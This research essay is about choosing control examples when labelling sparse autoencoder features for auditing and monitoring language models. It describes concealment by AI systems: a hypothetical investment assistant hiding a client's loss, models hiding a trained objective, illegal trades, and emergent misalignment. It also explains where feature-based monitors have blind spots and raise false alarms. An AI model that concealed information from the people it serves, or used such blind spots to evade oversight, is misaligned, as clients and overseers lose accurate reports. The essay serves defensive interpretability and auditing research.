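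### Comparing responses and training runs

Jiang and colleagues compared datasets by counting the responses in which each latent fires. They reused the SAE's existing labels, but some were poor, so they relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences before comparing models. Their own labelling method gives a language model ten random activating phrases and ten random non-activating ones. Comparing models this way used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as having a language model compare the responses directly.

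In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found the two approaches about equally accurate, but the SAE descriptions were often tied to particular words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the direct comparison described advice that is "unethical, dangerous, or harmful". One SAE description mentioned connecting words such as "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harmful actions. The connecting words are a concept that should have been removed, and someone who shortened this description might keep them and drop the mention of harm.

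Neither method noticed that a second model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely affected its answers.

The insider-trading tests by DeLeeuw and colleagues had a similar problem because they compared cases in which a model made an illegal trade with cases in which it refused. The features that differed most had labels about securities regulation, trading transactions, trade-execution code and quantity fields. Only one side contained trades, so the contrast could easily pick out trading instead of the decision to break the rules. Legal trades would have been better controls.

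*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) matched its controls more carefully. It studied models that give harmful answers on many subjects after training on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. The controls were copies of the same models trained on good advice in the same field, so features for medicine or law should shift equally in both. Still, most of the 200 features that shifted furthest in each direction had no obvious connection to alignment.

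The researchers read the labels and picked about 30 features per model to test by steering. In three of the models, steering with the selected features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for random features from the same pools. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict its effect. The labels therefore seem to have added information that the contrast between models could not provide, although the researchers also favoured features that shifted in more than one field.

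The labels in this result were either already published or written from top activating snippets, and they were still good enough to find features that matter. This counts against the view that labels need control examples.

None of the studies reviewed here varies only the control examples and measures the effect on a safety task. Researchers could run such a study on AuditBench by labeling the same SAE with several control sets, keeping the explainer and the agent fixed, and comparing success rates. Doing 16 runs on each of the 56 models would give 896 runs per set of labels, enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points.

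### One concealed loss and four sets of controls

For example, a hypothetical feature might fire when a model that manages investments hides a loss from a client. In 100 activating conversations, such a study might use a classifier that occasionally errs and find finance in 95, a loss in the account records in 95, and concealment in 90. The table gives each concept's odds ratio for four sets of 100 controls.

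| Controls | Finance | Loss | Concealment | Likely label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random text | 614 | 1,881 | 891 | "Adviser hides a client's investment loss" |
| Honest financial advice | 1 | 171 | 891 | "Hiding a loss" |
| Concealment outside finance | 614 | 361 | 1 | "Clients' investment losses" |
| The same conversations with the loss disclosed | 1 | 1 | 891 | "Withholding information" |

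Only the controls that show concealment outside finance remove "concealment" from the feature's label. An auditor who searches for hiding or deception will miss the feature if it is labeled using those controls. Controls that show honest advice and disclosed losses remove "finance", which matters more to someone building a monitor. A company might use the feature labeled "withholding information" to catch a coding assistant that hides bugs, but the feature would never fire there.

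Examples of concealment outside finance can serve as controls only if the feature doesn't fire on them. If it fired on hidden bugs or medical errors, the researcher couldn't find enough controls for this set, and would learn from the shortage that the feature can fire without a financial context.

The label for random text depends on the explainer reading both the account records and the answer, because a cheerful answer doesn't reveal concealment to someone who doesn't know about the loss. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues shows its explainer 32 tokens at a time, so the label would probably be "investment advice" whatever the controls were. Using the disclosed conversations as controls can even mislead such an explainer. The word "loss" then appears only in the controls, so the label might become "good news about investments".

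Pairs like the disclosed conversations already exist. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses 3,573 prompts, each with one response in which a model hides its trained objective and one in which it admits to having it. A follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, found that the relevant features showed almost no difference between the two kinds of response before the model was trained not to confess, and a much larger difference afterwards. This suggests that the features respond to more than the difference in wording.

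### Choosing controls by purpose

Labels for search should be broad, so random controls from the same corpus are the best choice. An auditor should also search for related words, since the features that did best for both DeLeeuw and Lim had labels about secrecy. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that can make the model misaligned. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts. The researchers named it "toxic persona", so a search for "deception" could easily miss it.

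Once a search has produced a list of similar features, close controls are better for telling them apart. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) starts with 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. It labels each feature from the six prompts that activate it most strongly relative to the other features on the same side (harmful or harmless). These labels might distinguish a feature for weapons from one for fraud, but both labels could omit "harmful request" because the features share it. They should therefore supplement the labels used for search.

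**Monitoring.** A monitor's controls should come from the service where it will run, in their natural proportions. Suppose an investment assistant has 100,000 conversations a day and hides a loss in 20 of them. The feature fires on 18 of those. Clients often discuss losses with the assistant, and the feature also fires on one in 1,000 of the honest conversations. That produces 100 false alarms a day, so only 15% of alarms are correct. If the monitor's owners had used web text as controls, where the feature fires on only one text in 100,000, they might have expected one false alarm a day and 95% of alarms to be correct.

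Steering experiments, which change a feature's activation, also need controls. Anthropic used matched prompts to find directions for test awareness in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When it suppressed them, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. As a control, it also tried directions from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These had smaller or non-significant effects, so disturbing the model's activations probably doesn't explain the rise by itself.

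Someone who reads a label later needs to know which controls produced it. A record for the concealed-loss feature could be short.

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Label without controls | "Investment advice to clients" |
| Label against random text | "Adviser hides a client's investment loss" |
| Label against disclosed losses | "Withholding information" |
| Source and cutoff | Assistant conversations; controls have zero activation on every token |
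| Known limits | Silent on concealment outside finance |

The label made without controls belongs in the record because poorly matched controls can't have removed a concept from it. There is also some evidence for keeping several labels separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined descriptions of what activates a feature with descriptions of its effect on the output, and the combinations generally did best across their tests. The results were worse when a language model merged the descriptions into one summary. Wu and Che treat automatic feature names as hypotheses and check them with new examples, edited prompts and interventions. It is sensible to treat the labels in the record the same way.

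### Cost and length

The explainer is affordable. With as many controls as activating snippets, one plain label and four contrastive ones would require about nine times as much text as a plain label alone, and would cost roughly $1,800 per million features at the prices of Paulo and colleagues. Close controls take more work. Someone has to write the conversations in which the model discloses the loss, run them through the model and check them, which is feasible for a few hundred features but not for a million.

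Label length is harder to deal with. The SAE tool in AuditBench starts from 50 features per token, which means 250 words per token with five-word labels and 1,000 with 20-word labels. Sheshadri and colleagues already found the raw output too long and noisy for their agent and had to filter it in several stages. Long labels can also confuse the judge models that score them, as probably happened with the expert label for "so far". An auditing tool could show only the short label written against random text by default and open the full record when an auditor selects a feature, but its search should cover every label in the record.

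A stronger objection is that auditors might gain more from other tools. In AuditBench, better ways of prompting the target model raised success by more than 20 percentage points, while SAE labels barely changed it. But prompting can reveal only what a model can be led to write. If a model hides losses only from certain clients, a label that mentions concealment could help the auditor choose which conversations to try.
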